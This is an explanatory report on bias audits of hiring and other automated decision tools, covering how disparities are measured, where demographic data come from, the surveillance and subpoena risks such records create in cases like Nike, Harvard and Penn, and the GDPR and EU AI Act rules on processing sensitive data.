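# Bias audits that need sensitive demographic data, and the surveillance risks they create

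## What a bias audit measures and why it needs to know people's groups

A bias audit tests whether a system's decisions or errors differ between groups of people. Employers, lenders, hospitals and public agencies now use software to rank job applicants, price loans or select benefit claims for review. An audit might compare how this software treats women and men, or Black and white applicants. The auditor therefore has to know each person's group, which is often a sensitive attribute, meaning a fact such as race, religion, disability or sexual orientation whose exposure can lead to harm or discrimination. For example, records that let an auditor count the Muslim applicants a tool rejected also identify which applicants are Muslim.

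### One audit, worked through

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and a hiring tool picks 260 of them for interview. Of the applicants, 600 belong to group A and 400 to group B. The tool selects 180 people from A and 80 from B. A group's selection rate is the number selected divided by the number who applied, so A's rate is 30% and B's is 20%. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group:

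$$\text{impact ratio for B} = \frac{80/400}{180/600} = \frac{0.20}{0.30} \approx 0.67$$

An applicant from B had two-thirds the chance of an applicant from A. This ratio is one way to express a disparity, which is a difference or ratio between two groups in an outcome or error rate. Both definitions match those in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which sets out the yearly audit that a 2021 city law requires for automated hiring tools. For tools that give scores instead of a yes or no, the rule instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

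Without the group column, the auditor can still count 260 selections in 1,000 rows, an overall rate of 26%. That total is consistent with a ratio of 0.67. It is also consistent with a tool that selected 156 people from A and 104 from B, which gives both groups a rate of 26% and a ratio of 1.00, or with a tool that selected all 260 from A and nobody from B. The auditor cannot tell these cases apart, even knowing that A has 600 people and B has 400. Another column, such as surname, might hint at who belongs to which group, but using it would mean guessing people's groups.

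Incomplete demographic data can also distort an audit. New York's rule leaves people of unknown group out of the ratios and requires employers to publish how many there were. In the rule's own worked example, the tool assessed 250 such people, compared with roughly 2,570 whom the auditor could count. Suppose that in the example above, 100 members of B decline to state their group, and that the tool had selected only five of them. The auditor now sees 75 selections among 300 people, a rate of 25%, and the ratio rises to 0.83 although the tool has not changed. That puts the ratio above four-fifths, the level below which a long-standing rule of thumb calls for a closer look. The rule of thumb is used by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against job discrimination.

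Small groups also make audits difficult, because a single decision can change their ratios substantially. The city's rule requires ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined. In its worked example, every racial group as a whole has a ratio of at least 0.84, but the ratio for Native American women is 0.79. The tool selected seven of the 17 women in that group, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. An auditor may leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but must give a reason and still publish the group's numbers.

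Impact ratios count decisions whether or not they are correct, while other measures count mistakes. The same employer might also use a tool that flags applicants whose qualifications look forged. The tool's false positive rate is the share of honest applicants it flags. If it flags 29 of 580 honest applicants in A (5%) and 38 of 380 in B (10%), the false positive rate gap is five percentage points, and an honest member of B is twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. To compute the gap, an auditor needs to know each applicant's group and whether their qualifications were forged. For a hiring tool, the equivalent information is hard to get because an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have done the job.

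None of these numbers proves unlawful discrimination. American lawyers call this kind of comparison adverse-impact analysis. Ogletree, an employment law firm, describes it as a statistical method, separate from the theories of liability that lawyers attach to it. That separation matters more than it used to. In June 2026 the US Justice Department declared the EEOC's guidelines on unequal outcomes unconstitutional. In December the EEOC voted 2-1 to stop collecting employers' figures on the race and sex of their workers (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race and sex*). New York's rule takes its categories from the form employers used to report those figures.

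### Why hiding the attribute from the tool does not remove the disparity

Building the tool without the sensitive attribute, an approach researchers call "fairness through unawareness", does not prevent bias because other inputs carry the same information. Suppose the hiring tool has no data on group but favours applicants who live in the north of the city, perhaps because most past employees lived there. It selects 35% of northern applicants and 10% of southern ones, regardless of group.

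| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants from the north | 480 | 160 |
| Selected (35%) | 168 | 56 |
| Applicants from the south | 120 | 240 |
| Selected (10%) | 12 | 24 |
| Total selected | 180 of 600 (30%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |

The tool treats A and B exactly alike within each district, yet the impact ratio is still 0.67. Removing district from the inputs probably wouldn't help, because school, commuting time and previous employer are likely to stand in for it. A model with hundreds of inputs can pick up the same pattern from many weak correlations, none of which looks suspicious alone. The impact ratio doesn't show whether the employer has a good reason to prefer people who live nearby.

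*Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) cites two real systems that behaved this way. Amazon scrapped a résumé-screening tool after it turned out to penalise experience with organisations such as "Women Who Code". A British university admissions algorithm counted the quality of an applicant's school and so marked down people from poorer schools. Andrus and Villeneuve read the evidence as showing that systems built on unawareness have often been just as discriminatory as whatever came before them.

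Part of the confusion comes from not distinguishing between using demographic data in a model and using it to audit the model. Engineers can build a model without this data while a separate auditor holds it. Finance staff interviewed for *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues, 2021) described such an arrangement. Engineers build a credit model without access to data on race, and a compliance team with special access tests the finished model and sends it back if it discriminates. The drawback is that the engineers may learn little about what their model did.

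### Where the group column comes from

The auditor can ask people which groups they belong to. Andrus and Villeneuve think such self-reported data are probably the most accurate and arguably the least intrusive, because people at least know that the record exists. But many people leave the question blank.

Another organisation may already hold the demographic data an audit needs. For example, *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the US Social Security Administration learns its beneficiaries' race by matching its files with Census Bureau surveys. Linking records saves people from filling in another form, but it needs legal permission and technical skill, and some matches will be wrong.

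If neither option is available, the auditor can use proxy inference, which means guessing a person's group from other facts. The usual American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), uses surname and address. It covers almost everyone at little cost and can be done without people's knowledge. Some government files still contain an older kind of guess, in which an official or a paid labeller looks at a person or a photograph and writes down a race.

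Which of these methods is best depends partly on how the discrimination happens. If landlords reject tenants because of their photographs, the race the landlord perceives is what matters, and Andrus and Villeneuve point out that an audit based on self-description can miss such discrimination. The more intrusive method would then be more informative.

### Why auditors often do without it

Two studies from the early 2020s examined how often the people responsible for testing systems had the data they needed. Both studies are now dated, and US rules in particular have changed since.

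Andrus and colleagues interviewed 38 practitioners from 26 organisations. Of the practitioners, 34 worked for for-profit technology companies, and about four-fifths worked in the United States. Almost all said that getting access to demographic data was a significant barrier. Most companies that gathered their own data had data on gender and age. Few practitioners outside employment, healthcare and the occasional financial service had data on race, so most did not test for racial bias. "Every time we do one of these assessments, people ask, 'Where's race?'" said one practitioner who worked in social media.

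Privacy law was one obstacle. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats race, religion, health and similar matters as special category data, which organisations may process only under listed exceptions. Few interviewees thought the regulation forbade bias testing outright, but their legal teams preferred to avoid the risk, even for users outside Europe. Discrimination law also discouraged testing. A company that measures a disparity and has no plan to fix it has created evidence against itself, and several interviewees thought it easier not to test. US law required lenders to record applicants' race for mortgages but almost entirely barred them from doing so for other credit.

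Other obstacles were more ordinary. Managers wanted bias work to improve the company's performance figures, and some interviewees worried about how a question about race would look from a firm already in trouble over data. When one social media team asked users whether they would share more about themselves to make search results more diverse, the consensus was no, because users suspected that the company would use the answers to decide what to hide from them. The researchers found many participants through their own contacts, mailing lists and LinkedIn, so the interviews are better evidence of what kinds of obstacles exist than of how common they are.

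Gupta and colleagues found much the same shortage in the US government, where it was largely deliberate. The Privacy Act of 1974 required federal agencies to practise data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping only the personal data they need, and restricted the sharing of records between them. The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980 made each new question on a form slow to approve. In 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to check their programmes for racial and other disparities, which they had to do within those limits. The researchers studied ten agencies that handle large numbers of claims, and read all 25 available plans that agencies had filed under the order and 531 public responses to a government request for comment.

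None of the ten agencies systematically collected demographic data that it could link to programme performance, and only two had a working process for linking records. Legal barriers prevented four agencies from collecting demographic data for some or all of their programmes. Of the 25 plans, 21 identified missing demographic data as a problem, but 13 explained only partially or generically, if at all, how the agency would address it.

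The worst case came from the Department of Agriculture. In 2011 it had forbidden staff to record people's race based on their appearance, but its software still required an entry for race as late as 2019. In a programme that paid farmers $25 billion to offset the effects of foreign tariffs, fewer than a third of recipients had stated their race, and employees had filled in most of the rest from appearance, without asking. A rule meant to limit data collection had made the department's data worse.

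Almost everyone who responded to the public request for comment called for more data, and Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that privacy objections are weak in principle. That inference seems hasty, because people and organisations that comment on a racial equity order are unlikely to represent the public. The same paper also reports deep mistrust of government surveys among minority groups, and fears at the Treasury that a question about race on the tax form would lead some people not to file. The proposed remedy is still careful. Agencies could link records to assess bias, but only the office doing the assessment would see the result, which would be kept from anyone who decides claims or selects people for investigation.

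### How the records can hurt the people in them

Restricting the data to one office protects against an official who might misuse it when deciding a claim. Andrus and Villeneuve list six risks, three to communities and three to individuals, and several would remain even with that restriction. They classify the risks using earlier scholarship and do not estimate how often each harm occurs. They also state explicitly that they do not oppose all data collection.

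Companies and governments can use fairness to justify building systems that monitor groups, which exposes communities to more surveillance. The groups they watch most closely tend to be those with the least power to refuse. People respond by withholding information. Many users of the dating app Grindr, for example, stopped sharing their HIV status on it when they learned that the company had passed the information to analytics firms. Withholding data doesn't protect people completely, because records from those who share theirs make it easier to infer things about similar people who don't.

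Audits can also harm communities by misrepresenting them. An audit that puts all Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders in one category can report a good average even when a poorer subgroup fares badly. Repeated comparison by race can also encourage readers to see a gap as natural to the group when it is caused by how others treat that group.

The remaining risk to communities that Andrus and Villeneuve describe is that whoever holds the data controls how fairness is measured. An employer with a poor impact ratio but a small false positive rate gap can publish only the gap, and the people who supplied the data have no say. Insurers, they write, used statistics to win acceptance for charging some groups more, which they called "actuarial fairness". An audit can also divert attention from whether anyone should use the system at all.

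The most direct risk to an individual is loss of privacy. An outsider may break into the file, an employee may look up a neighbour, or a government agency may demand the records. Andrus and Villeneuve do not treat breach and insider misuse as separate categories, but both cause the harm they describe, in which someone able to act on a person's sensitive attribute learns it. Their gravest example is detention and deportation, and they note that this can happen even if the file does not contain immigration status, since country of birth and language may reveal it.

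Removing names gives limited protection, because someone may still work out which person a record describes. *Social Risks of Use*, a guide from the non-profit Partnership on AI, explains that this re-identification is easiest for members of small groups, because fewer records share their attributes. In New York's example, the 17 Native American women would be far easier to identify than the 385 white women.

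Wrong demographic labels create a separate risk. A record may assign someone to the wrong group, or the form may have no category that fits, as happens to non-binary people when the only choices are male and female. These errors distort the audit and leave people with an official description that they would reject and may never have seen.

The last of the six is repurposing, which means using data for something other than what it was collected for. An organisation that collects sensitive attributes seldom knows every use that it or its successors will later find for them. Andrus and Villeneuve therefore want organisations to go back to people after an audit, tell them how it used their data, and ask whether they still agree. They think encryption and anonymisation can prevent some misuse, but that neither gives people a say over what happens to their data.

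## When demographic records were used for something else

The cases in this section involve the kinds of records a bias audit uses: job applicants' race and sex, contact lists from an inquiry into antisemitism, photographs a company gathered to make face recognition fairer, and official statistics. None involves the dataset of an AI bias audit in the strict sense. The employers' records come first because they are most like an auditor's. The cases show what can happen to such records, but not how often. Olson (2026), in *Civil rights agency moves to drop subpoena action against Nike*, explains that EEOC investigations normally stay confidential unless they lead to something public, such as a fine, a settlement or a lawsuit. An agency could therefore obtain an audit file without the public learning of it.

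### Breach, voluntary sharing and legal compulsion

In a breach, someone takes records without the permission of the organisation that holds them. In voluntary sharing, the organisation chooses to pass them on, as Grindr did when it gave users' HIV status to analytics firms. Under legal compulsion, a court or an agency with legal powers requires the organisation to hand them over.

Encryption protects a file from a thief but not from a court order, because the organisation has the key and must use it. A promise to the people in the file can deter the organisation from sharing it voluntarily, since breaking the promise may be unlawful, but does much less against a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. Bond, Schoeneck & King, a law firm that advises employers, writes that state privacy laws rarely override a federal subpoena. Deleting the file early works better, because an organisation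 cannot hand over data it no longer has.

In practice these categories overlap. An organisation that receives a subpoena often negotiates and hands over some of the material before a judge rules. Government departments also share records under agreements that no court has reviewed. In both cases, the people described in the records have no more say over the disclosure than if a court had ordered it.

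### How the EEOC obtains an employer's records

The EEOC enforces Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination at work based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An investigation begins with a formal accusation, called a charge. Workers file most charges, but any of the agency's commissioners can file one too.

Northwestern Mutual, a financial services company in Milwaukee, went through every stage of the process that follows. Mark McNulty, a white man who had worked there as an anti-money-laundering officer, filed a charge in March 2025 alleging that the company had denied him a promotion because its diversity policy favoured women and people of colour, and because he had complained about the policy. The company replied that he was not qualified for the promotions he sought and that it did not hire or promote by race or sex.

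The EEOC's *Memorandum in Support of Application for an Order to Show Cause* (2025) gives the agency's account of what came next. In May 2025 it sent the company 21 requests for documents. Seven concerned McNulty, his department and specific colleagues. The other 14 concerned the company's diversity programmes, including complaints about them and any training offered on the basis of race, national origin, sex or sexual orientation. The agency could make such broad requests because McNulty had also alleged that the policy harmed others like him. When the company refused most of the requests, the EEOC issued a subpoena. The company petitioned the EEOC to withdraw it, but the agency rules on such petitions itself and declined.

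The EEOC cannot enforce its own subpoenas, so in November 2025 it went to a federal court. It had to show that the demand was within its authority, was not too indefinite and was relevant to the investigation. An employer that loses on those points can still object that the demand is unduly burdensome, but the case law the agency cites requires it to prove that compliance would threaten its normal operations.

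The memorandum is one side's argument, but the precedents behind it favour the agency. In 1984 the Supreme Court observed that courts had given the EEOC access to "virtually any material that might cast light on the allegations". In 1990 it ruled, in an earlier dispute between the EEOC and the University of Pennsylvania, that the agency did not need a specific reason for each disclosure.

Northwestern Mutual argued that the EEOC should first identify an unlawful policy. The EEOC answered that it investigates to find out whether there is one. The company was still making its argument in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Northwestern Mutual Urges Court to Nix DEI-Focused EEOC Subpoena* (2026). (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion.) In July a judge ruled against the company and ordered it to give the agency information about its diversity policies and workplace training, according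 to Hoff's *EEOC Wins Bid To Wrest DEI Info From Northwestern Mutual* (2026).

This test does not require a judge to weigh the privacy of the people in the records. Title VII makes it illegal for the agency to release confidential material to the public, but the Supreme Court has held that the person who filed the charge does not count as the public. Northwestern Mutual said McNulty bore ill will towards certain employees and wanted a guarantee that he would not see the documents. The EEOC replied that it could share them with him if doing so would help the investigation, so a worker's file may reach a hostile former colleague as well as a government investigator.

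Courts set some limits on what information the EEOC can demand. Culicover and DeGroff (2026), two lawyers who write about workplace litigation, describe a ruling, *Psychological Dimensions*, in which the information the EEOC wanted had no connection to the complainant's experience or to the decision that harmed them. They think employers could cite the ruling to narrow a subpoena, although no employer was contesting the subpoena in that case. They also caution that it does not change the general test for relevance, and that the EEOC still often requests data on many applicants when it investigates screening tools used in hiring.

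An employer that has audited an AI screening tool already has a table linking each applicant's group to the tool's decision. Without an audit, the employer may have to assemble that table from scattered files, and can at least argue that the work is too burdensome.

### Applicants' and workers' records

Harvard University is now making the burden argument over records that closely resemble those a bias auditor would hold. In April 2025 Andrea Lucas, then the EEOC's acting chair, filed a charge alleging that Harvard had discriminated against white, Asian, male and straight applicants for faculty jobs. In June 2026 the agency subpoenaed records going back to 2018, including everything applicants had submitted and demographic data about them. The EEOC sued in September to enforce the subpoena.

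The Harvard Crimson's *EEOC Doubles Down on Faculty Hiring Subpoena, Opposes Harvard’s Discovery Request* (2026) reports that the subpoena covers about 1,389 searches and almost 41,000 applications, or roughly 30 applications per search. Most of the people in the files therefore never worked at Harvard. An analyst who had each applicant's demographic group and outcome could calculate the same selection rates and impact ratios as an auditor. But the files would also contain the applicants' names and application papers, which an auditor's table leaves out.

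Harvard estimates that finding the records would take thousands of hours and $1.2 million of faculty time. It also argues that the EEOC brought the case to punish the university for suing the Trump administration over frozen research money. As evidence, it says that the agency moved the investigation from Boston to Houston and that the confidential charge appeared in a conservative publication soon after Lucas filed it. Harvard says the government must have leaked the charge. The EEOC calls that accusation baseless and says that even an investigation with mixed motives can go ahead if the charge has some merit. As of mid-November 2026, the court had not ruled.

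The Nike case began with figures Nike had published itself. In May 2024 Lucas, then one of several commissioners, filed a charge that the company was discriminating against white employees. She cited its public descriptions of mentoring programmes, data showing more people from minorities in its leadership, and its goal that racial and ethnic minorities should make up 35% of its corporate workforce by 2025.

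The EEOC then asked for much more detailed records on how Nike chose people for layoffs and, as CBS News reported, how it tracked workers' race and ethnicity, with information going back to 2018. CNN's *Federal agency probes Nike over alleged discrimination against White employees* (2026) adds that the agency asked about 16 mentoring and career programmes that it said were restricted by race. According to Claims Journal's *Anti-Bias Agency Says Nike Complied With Subpoena, Drops Lawsuit* (2026), it also sought data on the workforce's racial make-up and a roster of employees chosen for mentoring and development.

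The roster reveals more about individuals than the other records do. A published figure for minority leadership identifies nobody in a company of Nike's size, but a list of people selected for a programme allegedly open only to some races comes close to a list of people by race, even without a column for race. Publishing group totals can lead an agency to demand the individual records behind them.

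Nike said it had already supplied thousands of pages and called the demands a "fishing expedition". The EEOC took Nike to court in February 2026. On August 12 the agency asked the judge to dismiss the case because Nike had supplied "information and documents responsive to the subpoena" between March and August, and the judge dismissed it the next day. Olson found it unclear whether Nike had provided everything the agency wanted. The investigation continues. Legal pressure led Nike to hand over records without a judge ever ordering it to.

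In November 2026 the agency sued a much smaller organisation, Sponsors for Educational Opportunity, which finds future law students summer jobs at prominent law firms. The EEOC alleges that the group advertised for and chose its law fellows on the basis of race, colour and national origin. Ward (2026), in *EEOC sues for documents from law firm internship program*, says the agency has made five requests for information.

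### Even-handed enforcement or intimidation

Lucas describes the Nike investigation as even-handed enforcement of Title VII, and has said that many common diversity programmes may be unlawful. In the Harvard case, the EEOC's lawyers argue that letting the university refuse would give academic institutions an exemption that other employers do not have. Title VII does protect people of every race, including white workers, and an agency that suspects an employer of choosing people for layoffs by race does need to see whom the employer laid off and what race they were.

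Critics object to the choice of targets and to the effect on companies that have done nothing wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Nike Probe to Serve as Test Case for EEOC's Efforts Against DEI* quotes one critic who thinks the administration uses subpoenas to "intimidate the private sector" into dropping programmes that may be legal. It also reports that America First Legal, a group founded by Stephen Miller, had urged the EEOC to investigate Nike months before Lucas filed her charge, and had sent the agency many similar requests about other companies. A political group's request for an investigation doesn't show that the charge was unfounded.

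None of these accounts describes the EEOC acting against an individual worker or applicant named in the records. The more immediate risk is that employers stop keeping such records. Some practitioners whom Andrus and colleagues interviewed already thought it safer not to test, because they feared documenting a disparity that their company would not fix. Since the Nike charge, a company that measures a disparity, sets a target to reduce it and publishes its progress also risks creating evidence for a claim against it by the group that was ahead. A cautious lawyer could argue against an audit on either ground.

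### The list of Jewish employees at Penn

In another case, the EEOC was investigating whether faculty and staff at the University of Pennsylvania had faced antisemitic harassment, some of it connected with campus protests after the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023. The agency wanted to identify people by religion so it could reach possible victims and witnesses, but the university had no data on employees' religion. Many employers have none. Bond, Schoeneck & King point out that employers must keep data on race and sex but not on religion.

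The agency therefore asked for names and contact details from records that might indicate a person's religion or experience of antisemitism. The July 2025 subpoena covered employees in Jewish studies, members of Jewish campus organisations, staff who filed complaints, people who attended the university antisemitism task force's 2024 listening sessions, and everyone who received a survey on antisemitism.

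This is proxy inference done by hand, without a surname model. Members of a Jewish organisation are much more likely than other people to be Jewish. As Andrus and Villeneuve had warned, contact lists can reveal an attribute that nobody has recorded, so an organisation cannot avoid the danger simply by leaving religion off its forms.

The sessions and the survey are the part of the demand most relevant to auditors. The university itself used them to try to find out how serious the problem was. People who came to describe their experiences then faced the possibility that attending would put their names on a government list. An auditor who interviews people about discrimination creates the same kind of record of who took part.

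Penn refused to supply the names of people whose inclusion could reveal that they were Jewish, and in November 2025 the EEOC went to court. On March 31, 2026, Judge Gerald Pappert ordered the university to comply. He said the subpoena had cleared a "low bar" and rejected the constitutional objections. He added one protection, barring Penn from revealing anyone's connection to a specific Jewish organisation.

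That protection hides how a name got onto the list, but not that it is there. A listed name would not prove that someone was Jewish, since some people would appear because they had received a survey or made a complaint, but it would make this considerably more likely. Jewish studies professors' names would be especially easy to match because universities usually publish their staff lists.

The government said it wanted to protect these employees from harassment. Critics replied that making a "registry" of Jewish people "conjures a terrifying history", as quoted in PhillyVoice's *Appeals court vacates order for Penn to submit list of Jewish students* (2026). Penn's Jewish Law Student Association, a scholarly academy for Jewish research and the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) joined the case to oppose the demand. So some of those with the closest interest in an inquiry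 into antisemitism opposed the agency's method.

The EEOC withdrew its subpoena on July 23, 2026, under a deal in which Penn dropped its appeal and agreed not to ask the court to cancel Pappert's decision. The broader investigation remained open, and the agency could still take legal action against the university (Wiessner, 2026, *US agency drops bid to force Penn to provide names*).

The other groups continued their appeal because they wanted the March decision thrown out. On October 6 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia vacated it, so it no longer has legal effect. Whitford (2026), in *AAUP Nets Legal Victory Against EEOC in Penn Case*, quotes Lorena Grundy, a vice president of the AAUP's Penn chapter, on why this mattered. A district court's decision never binds other judges, but the EEOC could have shown this one to the next university as proof that resistance would fail. Doing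 so now would not have much effect. The agency can still issue a similar subpoena elsewhere, and another judge would have to decide the question anew.

### Whether an anti-discrimination agency repurposes the data it obtains

Whether an investigation counts as repurposing demographic data depends on whose purpose matters. Employers record workers' race largely because of discrimination law, which the EEOC enforces. If the law's purpose is the one that matters, an EEOC investigation is one of the intended uses of the data.

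Whether a subpoena counts as repurposing should not depend on the race of the alleged victims. Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Renews Push for Schools Data in Native American Bias Probe* (2026) describes a New Mexico case in which the agency used the same subpoena power. While investigating discrimination against Native Americans, it sued the Gallup-McKinley County school district twice for information about applicants and employees. The district had sued the agency first. Anyone who calls the Nike subpoena repurposing only because the alleged victims are white would have to explain why the Gallup-McKinley subpoenas are not repurposing too.

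An employee who joined a mentoring programme gave their name to get a mentor. In an investigation, investigators may use the roster as evidence that the programme was illegal. The employee probably did not expect that use and may lose the programme because of it. A worker who ticked a box for race on a diversity form may likewise have expected their answer to be reported only as part of a total.

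It seems best to judge each kind of record separately. The EEOC is not really repurposing workforce race data when it uses them to test for racial discrimination, although the employer may have told staff too little about who could see the data. The mentoring roster was repurposed, and so were the Penn membership lists, because people did not join campus organisations to help the government find witnesses. The survey list is harder to classify. Penn used it to learn about antisemitism and the EEOC wanted it to investigate antisemitism, but the recipients had dealt with their university, not a federal agency.

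Repurposing in this sense can be lawful, and it can be meant to help the people concerned, but it still takes a decision away from them. Andrus and Villeneuve propose asking people again after an audit whether they still agree. This does not help against a subpoena, because neither the person nor the organisation is free to refuse. An auditor can tell people, before they answer, that an enforcement agency may be able to obtain what they say.

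### IBM's Diversity in Faces

The IBM case involved voluntary sharing, not a government demand. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. IBM's product misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. One likely cause of such gaps is that developers train and test their systems on too few images of some groups.

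In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset of about a million images intended to help researchers build fairer systems. IBM took the images from a much larger collection that Yahoo had assembled from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. The photographers had published their pictures under Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse them on certain terms.

To describe how varied the faces were without labelling anyone's race, IBM's researchers recorded skin colour, estimated age and gender, and measured features such as the distances between points on the face. These measurements are biometric data, which carry their own risk because they can also help software to recognise a person.

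NBC News reported in March 2019 that people in the photographs had not known about the dataset. A licence from the photographer covers the copyright in a picture, but it doesn't show that the person in it agreed to its use. IBM offered to remove images on request, but people could not easily find out whether they were included because IBM had not published a list of the photographs.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, an unusually strict law, requires a company to inform people and get their written consent before it collects a scan of their face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. In 2020 Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, two Illinois residents whose Flickr photographs were in the dataset, sued IBM. They also sued Amazon and Microsoft, which had obtained copies.

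In September 2020, a federal judge in Chicago rejected IBM's argument that the Illinois law does not cover information taken from photographs, and let the main claims go ahead. The plaintiffs suing Amazon and Microsoft alleged that the companies had used the dataset to improve their own face recognition products. The companies said their staff had looked at it and found it unsuitable. In October 2022, a federal judge in Seattle ruled for both companies because too little of what they did had happened in Illinois for the state's law to apply. The judge therefore did not need to decide whether they should have obtained consent.

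The people in the photographs lived in Illinois, but the companies had downloaded and examined the dataset elsewhere. The outcome shows that once an organisation has shared a dataset, the people in it may have to rely on the law of the place where the recipient works.

In this case, a fairness project reused photographs that people had shared for other purposes. The usual worry is the reverse, that data collected for fairness audits will be used for something else. The project's good purpose did not make consent unnecessary. Some later face datasets have instead used volunteers who agreed to take part.

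### Official statistics

The remaining cases concern censuses rather than bias audits. A census covers a whole population, and most countries legally require people to answer it. The cases are still useful because they show what a government can do with data on ancestry or nationality after promising confidentiality, and because some auditors use official data.

In the best-documented case, the US government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, out of their homes on the West Coast and into camps after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson have traced how the Census Bureau used answers from the 1940 census to give the army counts of Japanese Americans in small areas in 1942, in some cities down to the block. Although the counts contained no names, the army learned from them where to look and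 how many people to expect.

The usual methods of protecting individuals in statistics would not have prevented this, because the army needed the total for a large group. Removing names leaves that total intact. Adding random noise can conceal whether one person is in a table, but it is designed to keep totals for large groups roughly correct.

In 1943 the bureau went further and supplied the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, with details such as age, sex, citizenship and occupation. The Treasury Department, whose Secret Service protected the president, had asked for the information. Supplying it was legal because the Second War Powers Act of March 1942 had suspended the confidentiality of census records, and the suspension lasted until 1947. But these people had answered the census in 1940, when the law still protected their answers.

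Historians had argued for decades about how far the bureau cooperated. It long maintained that it had released only statistics, never names. In 2000 its director, Kenneth Prewitt, apologised for its role in the internment. Seltzer and Anderson published their evidence of the 1943 disclosure in 2007, but they did not find that the bureau had provided names for the removals on the West Coast. The evidence indicates that the bureau's counts helped the army organise those removals, and that its disclosure of names affected a small number of people elsewhere.

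Sixty years later the bureau again prepared tables about a minority under suspicion. In August 2002 it gave the Customs Service a list of larger towns and cities with at least 1,000 residents of Arab ancestry. In December 2003 it gave the agency's successor, part of the Department of Homeland Security, a breakdown by zip code that separated groups such as Egyptians, Iraqis and Lebanese. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, revealed the data sharing in 2004 after a freedom of information request.

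The bureau had broken no confidentiality rule, since it had drawn the tables from public statistics. Customs officials said they wanted to know which airports needed signs in Arabic. Critics questioned why airport signs required counts by zip code and country of origin. The documents did not establish how officials had used the tables. The bureau responded by making senior staff responsible for approving law enforcement requests for tables about sensitive groups, but the same disclosure would still have been legal.

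In England, the plan to share the data came before its collection. From autumn 2016, the Department for Education required schools to ask for pupils' nationality and country of birth in the regular school census, although parents could refuse to answer. The department said the answers would help it understand how migration affected schools. That December, campaigners obtained a copy of a 2015 agreement between the department and the Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration. It allowed the Home Office to request the details of up to 1,500 children a month, and an early version listed nationality among the items to be shared once schools began collecting it.

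The department had deleted that item from the agreement in October 2016 and said it would not pass nationality data to the Home Office, but many parents didn't believe it. Campaigners organised a boycott, and in 2018 the department stopped asking the question. The dispute was partly about existing school records, because the Home Office could still use pupils' addresses to trace families. The question could fail without the department sharing any answers, because families had learned of the agreement and enough of them left the boxes blank to make the figures less useful for studying migration in schools.

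## What the law permits, requires and forbids

Before collecting demographic data, an auditor has to check whether the law allows it. The answer varies with the country, the attribute and even the kind of loan. A US bank must ask a mortgage applicant about race but generally may not ask someone who wants a car loan. In the EU, an employer needs a special legal ground to record applicants' religion, even if its only aim is to find out whether its hiring software discriminates against Muslims.

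### The EU's general ban and the gap it left

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing special category data, and storing the data counts as processing. The categories are health, sex life and sexual orientation, race and ethnicity, religion and philosophical belief, political opinions, trade union membership, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify a person. Disability usually counts as health data.

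These categories only partly match the groups that EU discrimination law protects. Political opinions and trade union membership are special categories, although the EU's non-discrimination directives do not cover them. Age and gender are not special categories, as *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) points out, so an auditor comparing men with women needs only the legal basis that the GDPR requires for any personal data. Auditing a hiring tool by sex is therefore legally much simpler than auditing it by ethnicity. An audit by sex and ethnicity combined, which New York City requires, would fall under the ban.

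Article 9 has ten exceptions. One is explicit consent, but consent counts only if the person is free to refuse, and European regulators doubt that most employees and job applicants are. Another covers processing in the substantial public interest, which needs a law that authorises it and sets safeguards. National parliaments could pass such laws, and Britain did in 2018, while still an EU member, to let organisations monitor equality of opportunity. The EU as a whole had no equivalent for bias testing. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) described this gap just after the European Commission proposed to fill it, though only for companies that provide high-risk AI systems.

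The AI Act of 2024 kept that limit. It distinguishes a system's provider, which develops it or sells it under its own name, from its deployer, which uses it. High-risk systems include most tools for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. Article 10(5) let their providers process special category data to detect and correct bias. If an employer bought a screening tool, the vendor could use data on applicants' religion to test it for bias, but the employer, which dealt with the applicants, could not.

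Article 10(5) was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it never took effect because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and replaced it with Article 4a.

### The six conditions of Article 4a

An employer may want to know whether its screening tool rejects Muslim applicants more often than others. Article 4a lets it process data on religion for that purpose if it meets all six conditions as well as the GDPR's usual rules.

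Condition (a) is that other data, including anonymised data and synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones), would not work. For example, the employer could send the tool pairs of invented applications that differ only in a sign of religion, such as volunteering at a mosque. If that would reveal the bias, the employer may not use real applicants' religion. The other data must work "effectively", but the law does not specify how much worse an alternative has to be before the employer can reject it.

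Conditions (b) and (c) require the employer to set technical limits on re-use and apply state-of-the-art protection, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes and keeping the key elsewhere). Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality may have access, and the employer must document that access. A compliance team that keeps race data away from the engineers, like the one finance staff described to Andrus and colleagues, would partly meet condition (c).

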